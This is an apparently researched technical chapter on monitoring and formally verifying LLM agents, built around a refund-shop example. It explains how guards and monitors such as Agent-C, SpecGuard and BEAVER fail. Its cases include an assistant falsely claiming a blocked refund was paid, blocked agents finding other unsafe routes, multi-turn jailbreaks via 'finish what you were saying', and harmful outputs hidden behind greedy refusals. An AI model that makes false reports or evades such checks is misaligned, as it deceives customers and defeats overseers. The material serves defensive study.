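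The software also can't detect manipulation in a message that has the right form. In an auction experiment from the same study, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. The right bidder won every time, and a checker with access only to the bids also could not distinguish the two models.

### Actions and words

Every payment the refund assistant makes must pass through Agent-C, which can refuse it, but Agent-C doesn't check whether the assistant's replies are true. Suppose Ana asks for the refund on Ben's toaster. Agent-C blocks the payment, and the assistant replies, "I've refunded the toaster, and you'll have the money by Friday." Rule 1 holds because the record contains no payment, but Ana has a false promise that the shop may have to deal with. When the model writes text instead of a tool call, Agent-C checks only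 whether the run may end there, so it would let this reply through.

The difference comes from what each guard has to recognise. A payment call has a name, an amount and an order number, and only a few tools move money. A promise can be worded in countless ways, including "You're all set!", so a program must interpret free text before it can block one. The shop can reduce the risk by having the payment program write every payment confirmation from a fixed template, and by telling customers that no other message is binding. However, the assistant could still write something misleading next to the confirmation.

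Restricting what the assistant can do sometimes also restricts what it can say. If the assistant can't open Ben's order before Ben has identified himself, it can't read out the details to Ana, because it has never received them, though it could still invent an order. Once the assistant has legitimately retrieved private information, blocking further look-ups doesn't stop it from revealing that information.

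A rule about consent depends on the customer's words even when it restricts an action. For its tests, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gave the model a tool called action_confirmed, which the model calls to record that the customer has agreed. If the model calls it after the customer says "just get on with it", the constraint is satisfied although she never agreed. Concordat checks the customer's message directly, but it only looks for "yes", "yep" or "yeah", so "yes, but not that one" counts as consent. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button, which makes consent an event that needs no interpretation.

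### How enforcement fails

**Events can bypass the guard.** A guard on the refund tool cannot stop an employee from paying through another screen, or the assistant from sending money through a "goodwill credit" tool that no constraint mentions. Timing can cause the same problem. If the assistant sends two refund calls at once, both may pass the check before either payment is recorded. Concordat prevents this within a conversation by having the model make one call at a time. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the records it consults, which is false if a customer has two chat windows open. For rule 2, the check is safest in the payment database, which can reject a second refund record for the same order.

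**A blocked agent may keep trying.** Agent-C limits the number of attempts at each call, but after the error message the model can request the same forbidden refund again. Concordat ends a run when the agent reaches its limit on tool calls or text. Stopping doesn't break rules 1 or 2, but it leaves the customer without an outcome, which breaks rule 3. The shop could avoid this by having an ordinary program hand the customer to an employee after three blocked calls.

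An agent can also give up too soon. In 13 of the Haiku runs, only the standard agent passed, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after she repeatedly refused to say "yes". Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and ask again. In the GPT-4.1 runs that followed, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11. Because the model was also different, it is unclear how much the new instructions helped.

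Blocking can also lead an agent to commit other violations. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. They caution that this finding rests on one study. The Agent-C results on the same benchmark are much more encouraging. The effect of a block probably depends on whether there is a permitted way to reach the customer's goal and whether the agent can find it.

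**The constraints may block legitimate requests.** The retail policy in the Agent-C tests lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode. One constraint printed as an example accepts only the email look-up, so on its own it would shut out every customer who used the other method. Chains of constraints can also forbid more than the designer meant. If a refund requires an eligibility check and an eligibility check requires identification, the assistant can't tell an anonymous visitor whether an item would qualify.

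An agent that never pays a refund satisfies all of these constraints, so a perfect conformance score won't reveal the mistake. Concordat's check for dead ends catches some of these designs, but it accepts any final state as an ending. In Concordat's refund example, a failed identity check leads to "denied", so a customer who mistypes her user id once can't try again. A shop could find this fault before launch by having a model checker search for a conversation in which a customer makes one typing error and still gets her refund.

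## Turning free text into facts a checker can read

The refund shop's rules 1 and 2 concern events that ordinary programs record, such as a successful identity check or a payment. Rule 3 also depends on language, because customers ask for refunds, and the assistant may refuse them, in their own words. An *extractor* has to read each turn and decide which atomic propositions hold before a checker can apply the rule, so any proof about what people say in a conversation depends on the extractor.

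An extractor can miss a fact or report one that isn't there. The effect depends on the fact's role in the formula. Rule 3 requires each request to lead to a refund, a refusal or a handover, so four errors are possible:

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed request | "This kettle is going straight back to you." | The assistant can ignore the customer, and the checker reports nothing. |
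| False request | "I never asked for a refund." | The checker reports a violation if no outcome follows. |
| Missed refusal | "That one's past our 30 days, I'm afraid." | The checker reports a violation although the customer got an answer. |
| False refusal | "I can't find that order yet." | The checker treats the request as settled while the customer is still waiting. |

A more sensitive extractor would detect more requests, but it would also report more refusals that never happened, so it would prevent some missed violations and cause others.

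### Fifteen facts about a conversation

*SpecGuard*, the study of attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, describes one extractor in unusual detail. Its monitor uses 15 atomic propositions. Six describe the user's message, for example that it states a harmful objective or asks the assistant to continue. Seven describe the reply, for example that it contains step-by-step detail or amounts to an effective refusal. The other two carry over information from earlier turns, such as an objective the user has already established.

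The designers split verdicts such as "the assistant gave harmful help" into smaller facts that a person can check separately, so none of the 15 facts is itself a verdict. If one were, the extractor would already have made the judgement and the formula would add nothing. The designers also required each fact to depend only on the conversation so far, so a later message cannot change the record of an earlier turn.

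The extractor uses 52 text matchers and no language model. The matchers search short passages in Chinese or English for particular words, phrases and structures, such as a numbered list, a quantity with a unit, or a refusal. The extractor links each match to the text that produced it. Six more matchers connect a message such as "carry on" to an earlier objective.

Fixed conditions then determine which facts enter the trace. For example, the extractor records detailed help only if the reply contains evidence of a harmful subject, a procedure, and specific parameters or code, and does not effectively refuse. The user must also have asked for practical help, either directly or through a request linked to an earlier objective on the same subject. These conditions are meant to keep isolated keywords and safety advice from counting as harmful help.

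The same text always produces the same facts, so anyone can reproduce an alarm, but the designers have to anticipate how people will phrase things.

### One formula and its automaton

The monitor has ten formulas in LTLf, the temporal logic for finite traces. Each describes a forbidden conversation, so the monitor raises an alarm when a formula becomes true. Four formulas concern a single turn and six concern two adjacent turns. All ten require some help from the assistant, so a harmful request is never enough on its own. One of the six is:

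F(objective ∧ X(continue ∧ help))

The formula is true if the user states a harmful objective in one turn, then asks the assistant to continue in the next turn and gets "help". A reply counts as "help" if it has substantive content, has no effective refusal, and includes at least one of four kinds of detail: a procedure, a specific method, something that enables action, or content about a particular target.

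Its automaton has three states:

- In *searching*, a turn with a harmful objective leads to *pending*. Any other turn changes nothing.
- In *pending*, a turn with both "continue" and "help" leads to *violated*. Otherwise, a turn that states an objective again keeps the automaton in *pending*, and any other turn returns it to *searching*.
- Once in *violated*, the automaton stays there.

The table follows a customer who wants her neighbour's address, assuming that the extractor gets every fact right:

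| Turn | What happens | Relevant facts | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks about delivery times and gets an answer. | none | searching |
| 2 | She asks where Ben lives so that she can frighten him, and the assistant refuses. | objective | pending |
| 3 | She repeats the request, and the assistant refuses again. | objective | pending |
| 4 | She writes "Go on, finish what you were saying", and the assistant gives the address. | continue, help | violated |

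Her last message looks harmless by itself. If she had asked about a toaster between turns 3 and 4, the automaton would have returned to *searching* and this formula would have missed the violation. Another formula might still have caught it, because the propositions about earlier turns can record her objective. The four single-turn formulas need only two states because each turn can be checked on its own.

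In a live conversation, the monitor holds back each reply until the automata have processed its facts. It would withhold the address in turn 4 and leave the shop's software or staff to decide what to send instead. Each alarm comes with the formula, the turns and the passages that caused it.

### What the correctness theorem covers

*SpecGuard* includes a proof that each automaton accepts a trace exactly when the trace satisfies the corresponding formula. If E(D) is the trace that the extractor produces from a conversation D, the theorem establishes that:

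the automaton accepts E(D) ⇔ E(D) satisfies φ

The shop wants to know about T(D), the trace that a perfect reader would produce from the same conversation. The theorem supports a conclusion about T(D) only if the extracted trace agrees with T(D) on the facts in the formula. The paper acknowledges this limit and does not claim that extraction is error-free.

Some of the paper's tests have the same limit. In one, a program generated 5,000 random traces, 995 of which set off an alarm, and then reproduced all 1,652 records of matched formulas. The traces started as lists of propositions, so the test could not reveal mistakes in reading text. The paper gives no error rate for individual propositions, so its results on whole conversations are the main evidence about the extractor.

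### The test on 10,075 conversations

The researchers finalized the matchers and formulas before testing them on three sets of recorded conversations. Recall is the share of positive conversations that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative ones that did.

| Test set | Conversations | Recall | False-alarm rate | Extra positives caught by cross-turn formulas | Extra false alarms |
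|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 184 | 5 |

In SafeDialBench, a conversation is positive if the assistant violated a safety rule. In SafeMTData, it is positive if the user carried out a complete attack, even if the assistant refused at the end.

The last two columns are good evidence that checking across turns helps. The comparison used the same extracted facts with and without the six cross-turn formulas, so better extraction cannot explain the difference. With the formulas, the checker caught 381 more positive conversations and raised 20 more false alarms. Without them, recall would have been about 97%, 88% and 80%.

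The comparison with rival detectors is less fair, because the four open-weight guard models judged each turn in isolation. That puts them at a disadvantage when the evidence is spread over several turns. A conversation counted as flagged if a model flagged any of its turns, and the best recall among the models was 63%, 49% and 58% on the three sets. The disadvantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the four single-turn formulas did much better than the guard models, although those formulas could use some information from earlier turns.

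SafeDream, a detector that accumulates evidence over a conversation, comes much closer to SpecGuard. Its published recall on SafeDialBench is 91.8% with 6.6% false alarms, while SpecGuard averages 97.6% and 6.7%. This comparison is only approximate because the two sets of results come from different test procedures.

The paper's threat model assumes a user who adapts to the monitor, but the tests only replayed fixed conversations. Those users weren't responding to this monitor, so they had no reason to look for wording its matchers would miss. The recall figures therefore don't show how well the monitor would do against someone trying to evade it.

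The false-alarm rates also matter more in ordinary use than in the test, where 56% of the conversations were positive. Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's conversations contains a violation. At the rates for English, the monitor would raise about 110 false alarms for every violation it caught. Staff could not keep reviewing them all, and automatic blocking would interrupt more than a tenth of the conversations that contain no violation.

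### Tracking what each claim rests on

Wording alone does not show whether a reply still makes sense after the facts have changed. The assistant might tell a customer that she can return her kettle because of a delivery date that the courier has since corrected. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, describe a verifier for this kind of mistake. It uses a language model, the *interpreter*, to translate each message into one or more of eight operations:

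| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observe | adds a reported fact |
| Hypothesize | adds an explanation or proposal and the claims it rests on |
| Support | adds evidence for a claim |
| Undermine | weakens a claim |
| Revise | abandons a claim |
| Resolve | settles a claim |
| Expand awareness | introduces a possibility that nobody had considered |
| Question | records an open question |

An ordinary program applies these operations to a map of the conversation. Like the commitment stores in dialogue games, the map records who has asserted what. It also records which claims depend on which others and whether each claim is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

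To check a proposed reply, the program starts from the claim the reply makes and follows the links to every claim it depends on. It accepts the reply only if all these claims are active or resolved. This step needs no language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map.

For example, on 10 October the map for a refund conversation might contain these active claims:

| Claim | Rests on |
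|---|---|
| A. The courier delivered the kettle on 20 September. | nothing further |
| B. The customer's photo shows a crack. | nothing further |
| C. The customer is within the 30-day return period. | A |
| D. The shop owes her a refund. | B and C |
| E. She wants the money on her original card. | nothing further |

The courier now corrects the delivery date to 20 August. The interpreter should record the new date and revise claim A. The program then marks A as abandoned and follows the links backwards to find what else is affected. C depends on A, and D depends on C, so the program reports C and D but not B or E.

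C and D keep their "active" status until somebody reconsiders them. The reply "We owe you a refund" still fails the check, because the links lead from D through C to the abandoned claim A. A search that followed only one link would have found C and missed the refund decision.

He and colleagues prove that the full search returns exactly the claims with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. In one of their examples, a team chooses software for shared editing partly because nobody has confirmed plans for documents that people will edit for months. When someone confirms those plans a week later, the search returns only that decision. It leaves out an earlier decision not to write the software from scratch, because that decision was based on a six-week deadline.

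They also tested the search on 64 scenarios in which they supplied the correct links. The full search was exact in all 64, while the one-step search was exact in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of reasoning, so the program's advantage on these short chains is that it needs little compute and is predictable.

The proof covers only recorded links. If the interpreter fails to record that C depends on A, the program will accept the refund reply after the courier's correction. The proof also assumes somebody has matched the reply to the right claim, which also requires interpretation.

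The acceptance rule is also strict, because every one of a claim's supports must remain valid. If the courier had also reported the crack and later withdrawn the report, the program would reject a reply about the damage even though the photo still showed it. Additional evidence can therefore make a claim easier to reject. This caution is reasonable before a payment, but it could block many correct replies in ordinary conversation.

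A reply that passes may also be false. If a customer lies about posting a parcel, the interpreter can record her statement as an observation, and replies based on it will pass. He and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the record of the conversation, but the customer writes half of that record.

### Ready-made updates and raw text

Some benchmarks supply each change of fact in structured form. This let He and colleagues compare a map built from these updates with one that a GPT-4o interpreter built from the raw text. In both cases, another language model answered questions using claims from the map.

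The FactConsolidation benchmark presents long lists of facts, later replaces 35% to 40% of them, and asks about the current ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, accuracy on questions about a single fact was 98.0% with ready-made updates and 97.5% with raw text. On questions that combine several facts, it was 73.5% and 74.0%, respectively. The ReviseQA benchmark asks a model to reconsider a conclusion after each of seven edits. Across five models, the source of the updates changed the share of scenarios with the first two answers right by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the share with all seven right by at most 1.9 points.

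These results suggest that reading the text reduces accuracy very little, but the texts were unusually easy to interpret. The facts in FactConsolidation are numbered, and a higher number means a newer fact. The edits in ReviseQA are explicit, and GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a relevant premise. A customer is more likely to make a vague correction, such as "oh wait, that was the other one".

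The interpreter did much worse on two realistic workplace conversations that He and colleagues wrote themselves. They measured how often it chose exactly the right set of operations for a turn, with each model reading each conversation five times:

| Conversation and instructions | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging (13 turns), brief descriptions of the operations | 11% | 31% |
| Debugging, full definitions | 54% | 40% |
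| Debugging, full definitions and the current state of the map | 63% | 52% |
| The four debugging turns with key changes, same instructions | 30% | 50% |
| Software choice (19 turns), full definitions | 63% | 65% |

Exact match is a strict standard because one extra operation makes the whole turn count as wrong. On the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.91 and GPT-4o 0.81 in the best debugging condition. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The poor results on key changes are still a concern because the verifier relies on those turns to detect that a claim no longer holds.

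A further test used 20 long, open-ended conversations, for which no ready-made updates exist. On questions whose evidence had changed, models using the map scored 0.249 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.202 for models that searched the conversation for relevant passages. When the evidence had not changed, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353. The map seems to help with revised facts, but both methods scored low. All these benchmark scores measure how well a model answers questions, not how often the verifier would wrongly accept or reject a reply.

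### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a tool that combines several language models with a logical solver. Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. The company uploads a document, such as a returns policy, and the service turns it into variables and logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes what happens when a customer then asks a question:

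1. Several language models independently translate the question and the chatbot's answer into values for the variables.
2. The service compares the translations. Its confidence score is the proportion of models whose translations have the same meaning.
3. If enough models agree, a solver checks the translation against the rules.

In AWS's example, a full-time employee who has worked for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible. The models translate her question as isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer as eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The policy contains this rule:

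isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

The answer follows from the rule, so the solver returns "valid". It would return "invalid" if the answer contradicted the rules, and "satisfiable" if the answer were consistent with the rules but did not follow from them.

This rule specifies who is eligible but not who is ineligible. If it were the only rule and the chatbot told a part-time employee that she was eligible, the result would be "satisfiable", not "invalid". Newcomb and Ochoa found that language models made a similar mistake when translating a permission with exceptions. To catch false promises of refunds, a shop would need a rule that an order is eligible *only* if it meets the conditions.

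AWS acknowledges that the translation "may contain errors" and calls only the solver's step mathematically sound. Comparing translations from several models exposes some errors, but the models can all make the same mistake. If they all translate "I've sent it back" to mean that the warehouse has received the kettle, the translation is wrong even though its confidence score is 1.0. Accuracy also depends heavily on how the company describes its variables. If a description doesn't explain how to convert years into months, the models may not translate "two years" reliably.

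A "valid" result covers only the parts of the text for which the policy has variables. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The checks may return "valid" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. They also list the parts of a text they could not translate, which developers should treat as a warning. The checks do not block anything themselves or protect against manipulated input.

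The rules can compare values and combine conditions, but they have no operators for time, so they are better suited to checking what the assistant tells customers about the returns policy than to checking the order of its actions.

AWS has made broader claims in its announcements. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, without stating that the proof depends on a correct translation. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". According to a summary of the 2025 launch, AWS News' *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the figure refers to "detecting correct AI responses".

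That phrase could mean that the checks approve 99% of correct responses, or that 99% of the responses they approve are correct. On the first reading, a program that approved everything would score 100%. The second is closer to what a shop needs, but the score would depend on how many wrong responses the test contained. Neither reading gives the share of wrong responses that the checks catch, and "up to" means the figure is a best case.

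### How extraction errors accumulate

Even a good extractor can make a formula unreliable, because most formulas need several facts. Suppose a violation involves two facts, and the extractor detects each 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it detects both in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases. Without that assumption, the rate can be anywhere from 90%, if the two misses never happen together, to 95%, if they always do.

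The formula about the neighbour's address needs at least four facts: an objective, a request to continue, substantive content and some kind of detail. If the extractor detected each fact 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would detect all four only 81% of the time. SpecGuard reduces this problem by accepting any of four kinds of detail and by using overlapping formulas, so one formula may catch what another misses.

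False alarms accumulate over turns. If the extractor causes a false alarm in 1% of turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-turn conversation is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation at 1%, the shop would need a rate of about 0.05% per turn. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a customer whose writing confuses the extractor once will probably confuse it again. False alarms would then be concentrated in fewer conversations. With a rate of 1% per turn, the share of conversations affected could range from 1%, if the same customers caused false alarms in every turn, to 20%, if no conversation had more than one.

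In the SpecGuard test, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 10.7% on English conversations, which averaged about five turns. If errors were independent across turns, that would mean a false-alarm rate of about 2.3% per turn, or 37% over 20 turns. The true figure for long conversations may well be lower. In the same test, the monitor's F1 score was slightly better for conversations of five or more turns than for those of three or four. But F1 combines misses with false alarms, so we can't tell from it how either changes with length.

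A single error can also affect the rest of a conversation. If an extractor wrongly records that Ana has proved her identity, rule 1 counts as satisfied for her account from then on. The map of claims has a similar weakness, because a missing link stays missing until somebody adds it. If an interpreter gets 63% of turns exactly right and its errors are independent, it has about a 0.2% chance of getting all 13 turns of a conversation right. Many of its errors will not affect the claim a reply depends on, but the shop cannot tell in advance which ones will.

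These calculations treat errors as random. An adaptive user can choose her words, so an extractor that misses 5% of ordinary requests might miss every request phrased in a particular way. The safest remedy is to avoid extraction for the facts that matter most. The shop could give customers a "Return an item" button and make the assistant record each refusal through a tool. Rule 3 would then depend on the extractor mainly for customers who type their request and for refusals that the assistant fails to record. For those cases, employees could label a sample of the shop's conversations and measure how often the extractor gets each proposition wrong.

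## Computing what a language model can say after a given prompt

An extractor reads a reply after the assistant has written it. Someone who can run the language model can also calculate, before customers use it, how likely it is to write a reply that breaks a rule. This calculation doesn't require a dialogue protocol, because the model's probabilities define which replies are possible.

### Text generation as a Markov chain

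A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the reply.

With a fixed prompt, a language model's token-by-token generation of a reply is a *Markov chain*, a transition system in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Each state is a partial reply, starting with the empty one, and each move adds a token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

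Suppose the payment program has just blocked Ana's attempt to get a refund on Ben's toaster, and the assistant has to answer her. If the assistant starts with "I've" with probability 0.08, and after "I've" continues with "refunded it." with probability 0.75, the probability of this false reply is 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06.

The designer can define a proposition, *promise*, that is true of any partial reply that has told Ana she will get the money. The shop's requirement is then a reachability formula in PCTL, the probabilistic logic introduced earlier:

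P≤0.001[F promise]

To check it, a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that reach a promise and compares the total with one in 1,000. This is difficult because there are so many paths. With 50,000 tokens to choose from at each of 100 steps, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts. Unlike conversations in the refund model, different texts never lead to the same state, so the chain is a tree.

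### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

One response is to cut off the unlikely branches. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, introduced a tool called LLMChecker that does this in four steps:

1. It gets the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. It keeps the likeliest tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, or until it has a set number of them.
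3. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state, where the text stops.
4. It repeats this for every text it has kept, up to a chosen length. A separate program scores each text, for example by counting male and female words, and the model checker Storm answers the PCTL query.

Computing what a model can say works best when a few tokens have most of the probability. Across 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens had a combined probability averaging more than 90% for Google's Gemma models, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same level. Even with only three choices per step, 20 steps give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. The published runs cover two to ten tokens.

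In one test, Mistral-7B continued the words "The player won because" for five tokens, with up to 15 candidate tokens at each step. The resulting chain had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build and seven to check. The probability of a male-leaning continuation was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for a female-leaning one. In another test, Gemma-7B continued the opening words of *Lolita*. Its next five tokens closely matched the novel with probability 33%, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

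These results are exact for the shortened chain. For the full model, 3.65% is only a lower bound, because some of the discarded texts may also lean male. That test used a threshold of 0.8, so even if 15 tokens always reached it, the chain was guaranteed to retain only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability. In the ten-token tests, which used a threshold of 0.6, the guaranteed share was 0.6%. The chains may have retained much more, but the published results do not include the discarded probability.

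A result of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model never writes such a text, and it may not even be good evidence of that. BERT and Gemma-7B both scored zero for male and female text, but Gross and colleagues report that neither produced useful output from that opening.

### Bounds from above and below

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) presents a method that tracks the probability of unexplored replies and includes it in the result. The method needs a *judge*, a program that checks whether a complete reply breaks the rule. The judge must always give the same answer for the same text.

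At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable text that it has not yet resolved. If the text is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to find the probability of each possible next token. If the text is complete, the judge checks whether it is acceptable. An acceptable reply raises the lower bound on the probability of acceptable replies, and an unacceptable one lowers the upper bound.

The table applies this to the assistant's answer to Ana. The probabilities are invented, and each step adds a phrase instead of a token to keep the example short.

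| Step | Most probable unresolved text | Result | Bounds on "no promise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty reply), 1.00 | "I can't" 0.70, "Let me" 0.18, "I've" 0.08, other openings 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "I can't", 0.70 | "I can't refund that order." 0.60, "I can't do it here, but" 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "I can't refund that order.", 0.60 | no promise | 0.60 to 1 |
| 4 | "Let me", 0.18 | "Let me fetch a colleague." 0.15, others 0.03 | 0.60 to 1 |
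| 5 | "Let me fetch a colleague.", 0.15 | no promise | 0.75 to 1 |
| 6 | "I can't do it here, but", 0.10 | "I can't do it here, but you'll have the money by Friday." 0.07, others 0.03 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 7 | "I've", 0.08 | "I've refunded it." 0.06, others 0.02 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 8 | "I can't do it here, but you'll have the money by Friday.", 0.07 | promise | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| 9 | "I've refunded it.", 0.06 | promise | 0.75 to 0.87 |

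The shop set a tolerance of 0.05, so the search stops when no unresolved text has a higher probability than that. The remaining texts have a combined probability of 0.12, which is the gap between the bounds. The assistant makes a false promise with a probability between 0.13 and 0.25, and these bounds do not depend on a random sample. Stopping earlier would have given wider but still correct bounds.

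BEAVER also discards very unlikely tokens to save memory, but it counts their probability in the upper bound, so the true value stays between the lower and upper bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that explores one text per run of the model can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so any such method has to explore every incomplete text whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER explores only those.

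The experiments tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. Replies were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others. A prompt counted as safe if the probability of an acceptable reply was proven to be at least 90%, as risky if it was proven to be below 90%, and as undecided if neither was proven.

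On toxicity, Gemma 3 12B had 281 risky prompts, 1 safe and 18 open, while Qwen3-4B had 54 risky, 142 safe and 104 open. On insecure code, between 120 and 161 prompts stayed open for each model. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a method that samples whole replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are just as certain, but with the same budget it identified only 52 of Gemma's risky toxicity prompts. It has to generate each reply from the beginning, and repeated replies add nothing to the total.

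A prompt in the "safe" category can still produce a bad reply one time in ten, which would be too often for false refund promises. To prove that bad replies occur at most once in 1,000 times, BEAVER would have to leave no more than 0.1% of the probability unresolved, but in the toxicity test its bounds for Qwen3-4B were 22 percentage points apart on average.

BEAVER needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't expose. Long replies are also a problem because the number of texts above the tolerance grows. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled pieces of reasoning and computed bounds for the answer that followed each one. On the code task, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the judge, the final answer was still certain to be risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for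 the other, so checking the reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

### From one prompt to many

To extend these results to a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger collection. BEAVER's verdict on each prompt is certain, but the share of risky prompts in the whole collection is an estimate. They calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email collection were risky for every model. The corresponding figure for insecure code was 27%, while for toxicity it ranged from 14% to 90% depending on the model. (The paper's introduction gives 42% for all the tasks, but the detailed results support it only for the emails.)

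The method counts undecided prompts as not risky, so it gives a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, not an upper bound. A shop that wanted reassurance would instead need to count the prompts BEAVER had proved safe and calculate a lower bound on their share. It would also need to use prompts from its own customers' conversations, because the published collections contain deliberately provocative ones.

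### Proving that rare harm is possible

BEAVER explores the most likely texts first, so it may stop before it reaches a violation that occurs once in a million replies. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues look for such violations directly in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). They use the fact that any part of the tree gives a valid lower bound on the probability of harm. If the search has found harmful texts with a combined probability of 0.001, the total is at least 0.001, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

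The search can therefore rely on guesswork, favouring branches where the model's activations resemble those for known harmful replies. A poor guess weakens the bound but does not make it false. The method also assumes that a text stays harmful once it has become harmful, so the search can count the whole probability of a harmful partial reply without exploring its continuations. An error in the code could still make the bound false. As printed, the second half of the procedure does not remove a harmful text after counting it, so a program that followed it literally could count the same probability twice.

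The experiments allowed only 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Sampling within this budget found no harmful replies, so it gave a lower bound of zero. For one prompt, the new search proved that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful reply with probability at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 2.4 million replies. Only sampling gave an upper bound, which was 5.2% with 95% confidence. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, partly because the sample was tiny (an upper bound of 5.2% corresponds to about 70 replies). For another prompt, the lower bound for Microsoft's Phi-4 was at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which shows that harm is possible but has little practical significance.

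The bounds also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that makes the software favour likely tokens more strongly as it is lowered. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the lower bound for the same Llama prompt to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. BEAVER's published bounds apply only at temperature 1.

A lower bound on harm can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and found that it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER with the same budget. However, they looked for violations with a probability above 10%, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare ones.

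### What lies behind a refusal

Many safety tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. The model then gives the same reply each time, so the test does not show what else the model might have written. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) measures the total probability of harmful replies when the greedy reply is a refusal.

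They build a shortened tree as LLMChecker does, have a language model judge the texts at the ends of its branches, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They tested four models on 100 requests for harmful help. None of the models gave a harmful reply under greedy decoding, but their harmful probabilities differed widely:

| Model | Harmful greedy replies | Harmful probability in the shortened tree |
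|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 |

A shop that tested its assistant with greedy decoding could likewise see a polite refusal every time and miss a false promise that is almost as likely. After exactly the same prompt, customers could see that promise if the live system sampled tokens at random, but not if it also used greedy decoding.

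The paper's settings allow two choices at each of eight steps, so a tree has at most 256 short texts. The judge therefore assesses only how a reply begins, and an opening that sounds cooperative may lead to nothing harmful. To check whether the results carry over to full replies, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full replies to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. Prompts with more harmful probability in the tree also tended to produce harmful replies more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The measure is therefore useful for comparing prompts, but it does not establish the probability that a full reply is harmful.

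### What each result depends on

The results differ in how certain the calculation is and in who or what decides that a text breaks the rule:

| Result | Certainty of the calculation | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLMChecker's probability for the shortened chain | exact | word counts, text matching or a sentiment model |
| BEAVER's bounds for one prompt | certain | a list of addresses, code-checking rules or a toxicity classifier |
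| BEAVER's minimum share of risky prompts | 95% or 99% confidence | the same judges |
| Lower bound of Nazeri and colleagues | certain | a short list of words in three of the four experiments |
| Upper bound from sampling in the same experiments | 95% confidence | the same judges |
| Harmful probability measured by Kapoor and colleagues | exact for the shortened tree | a language model |

Even when the calculation is certain, it is about the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong, as an extractor's can. One remedy is for staff to read the most likely replies themselves. In the example with Ana, four complete replies account for 88% of the probability.

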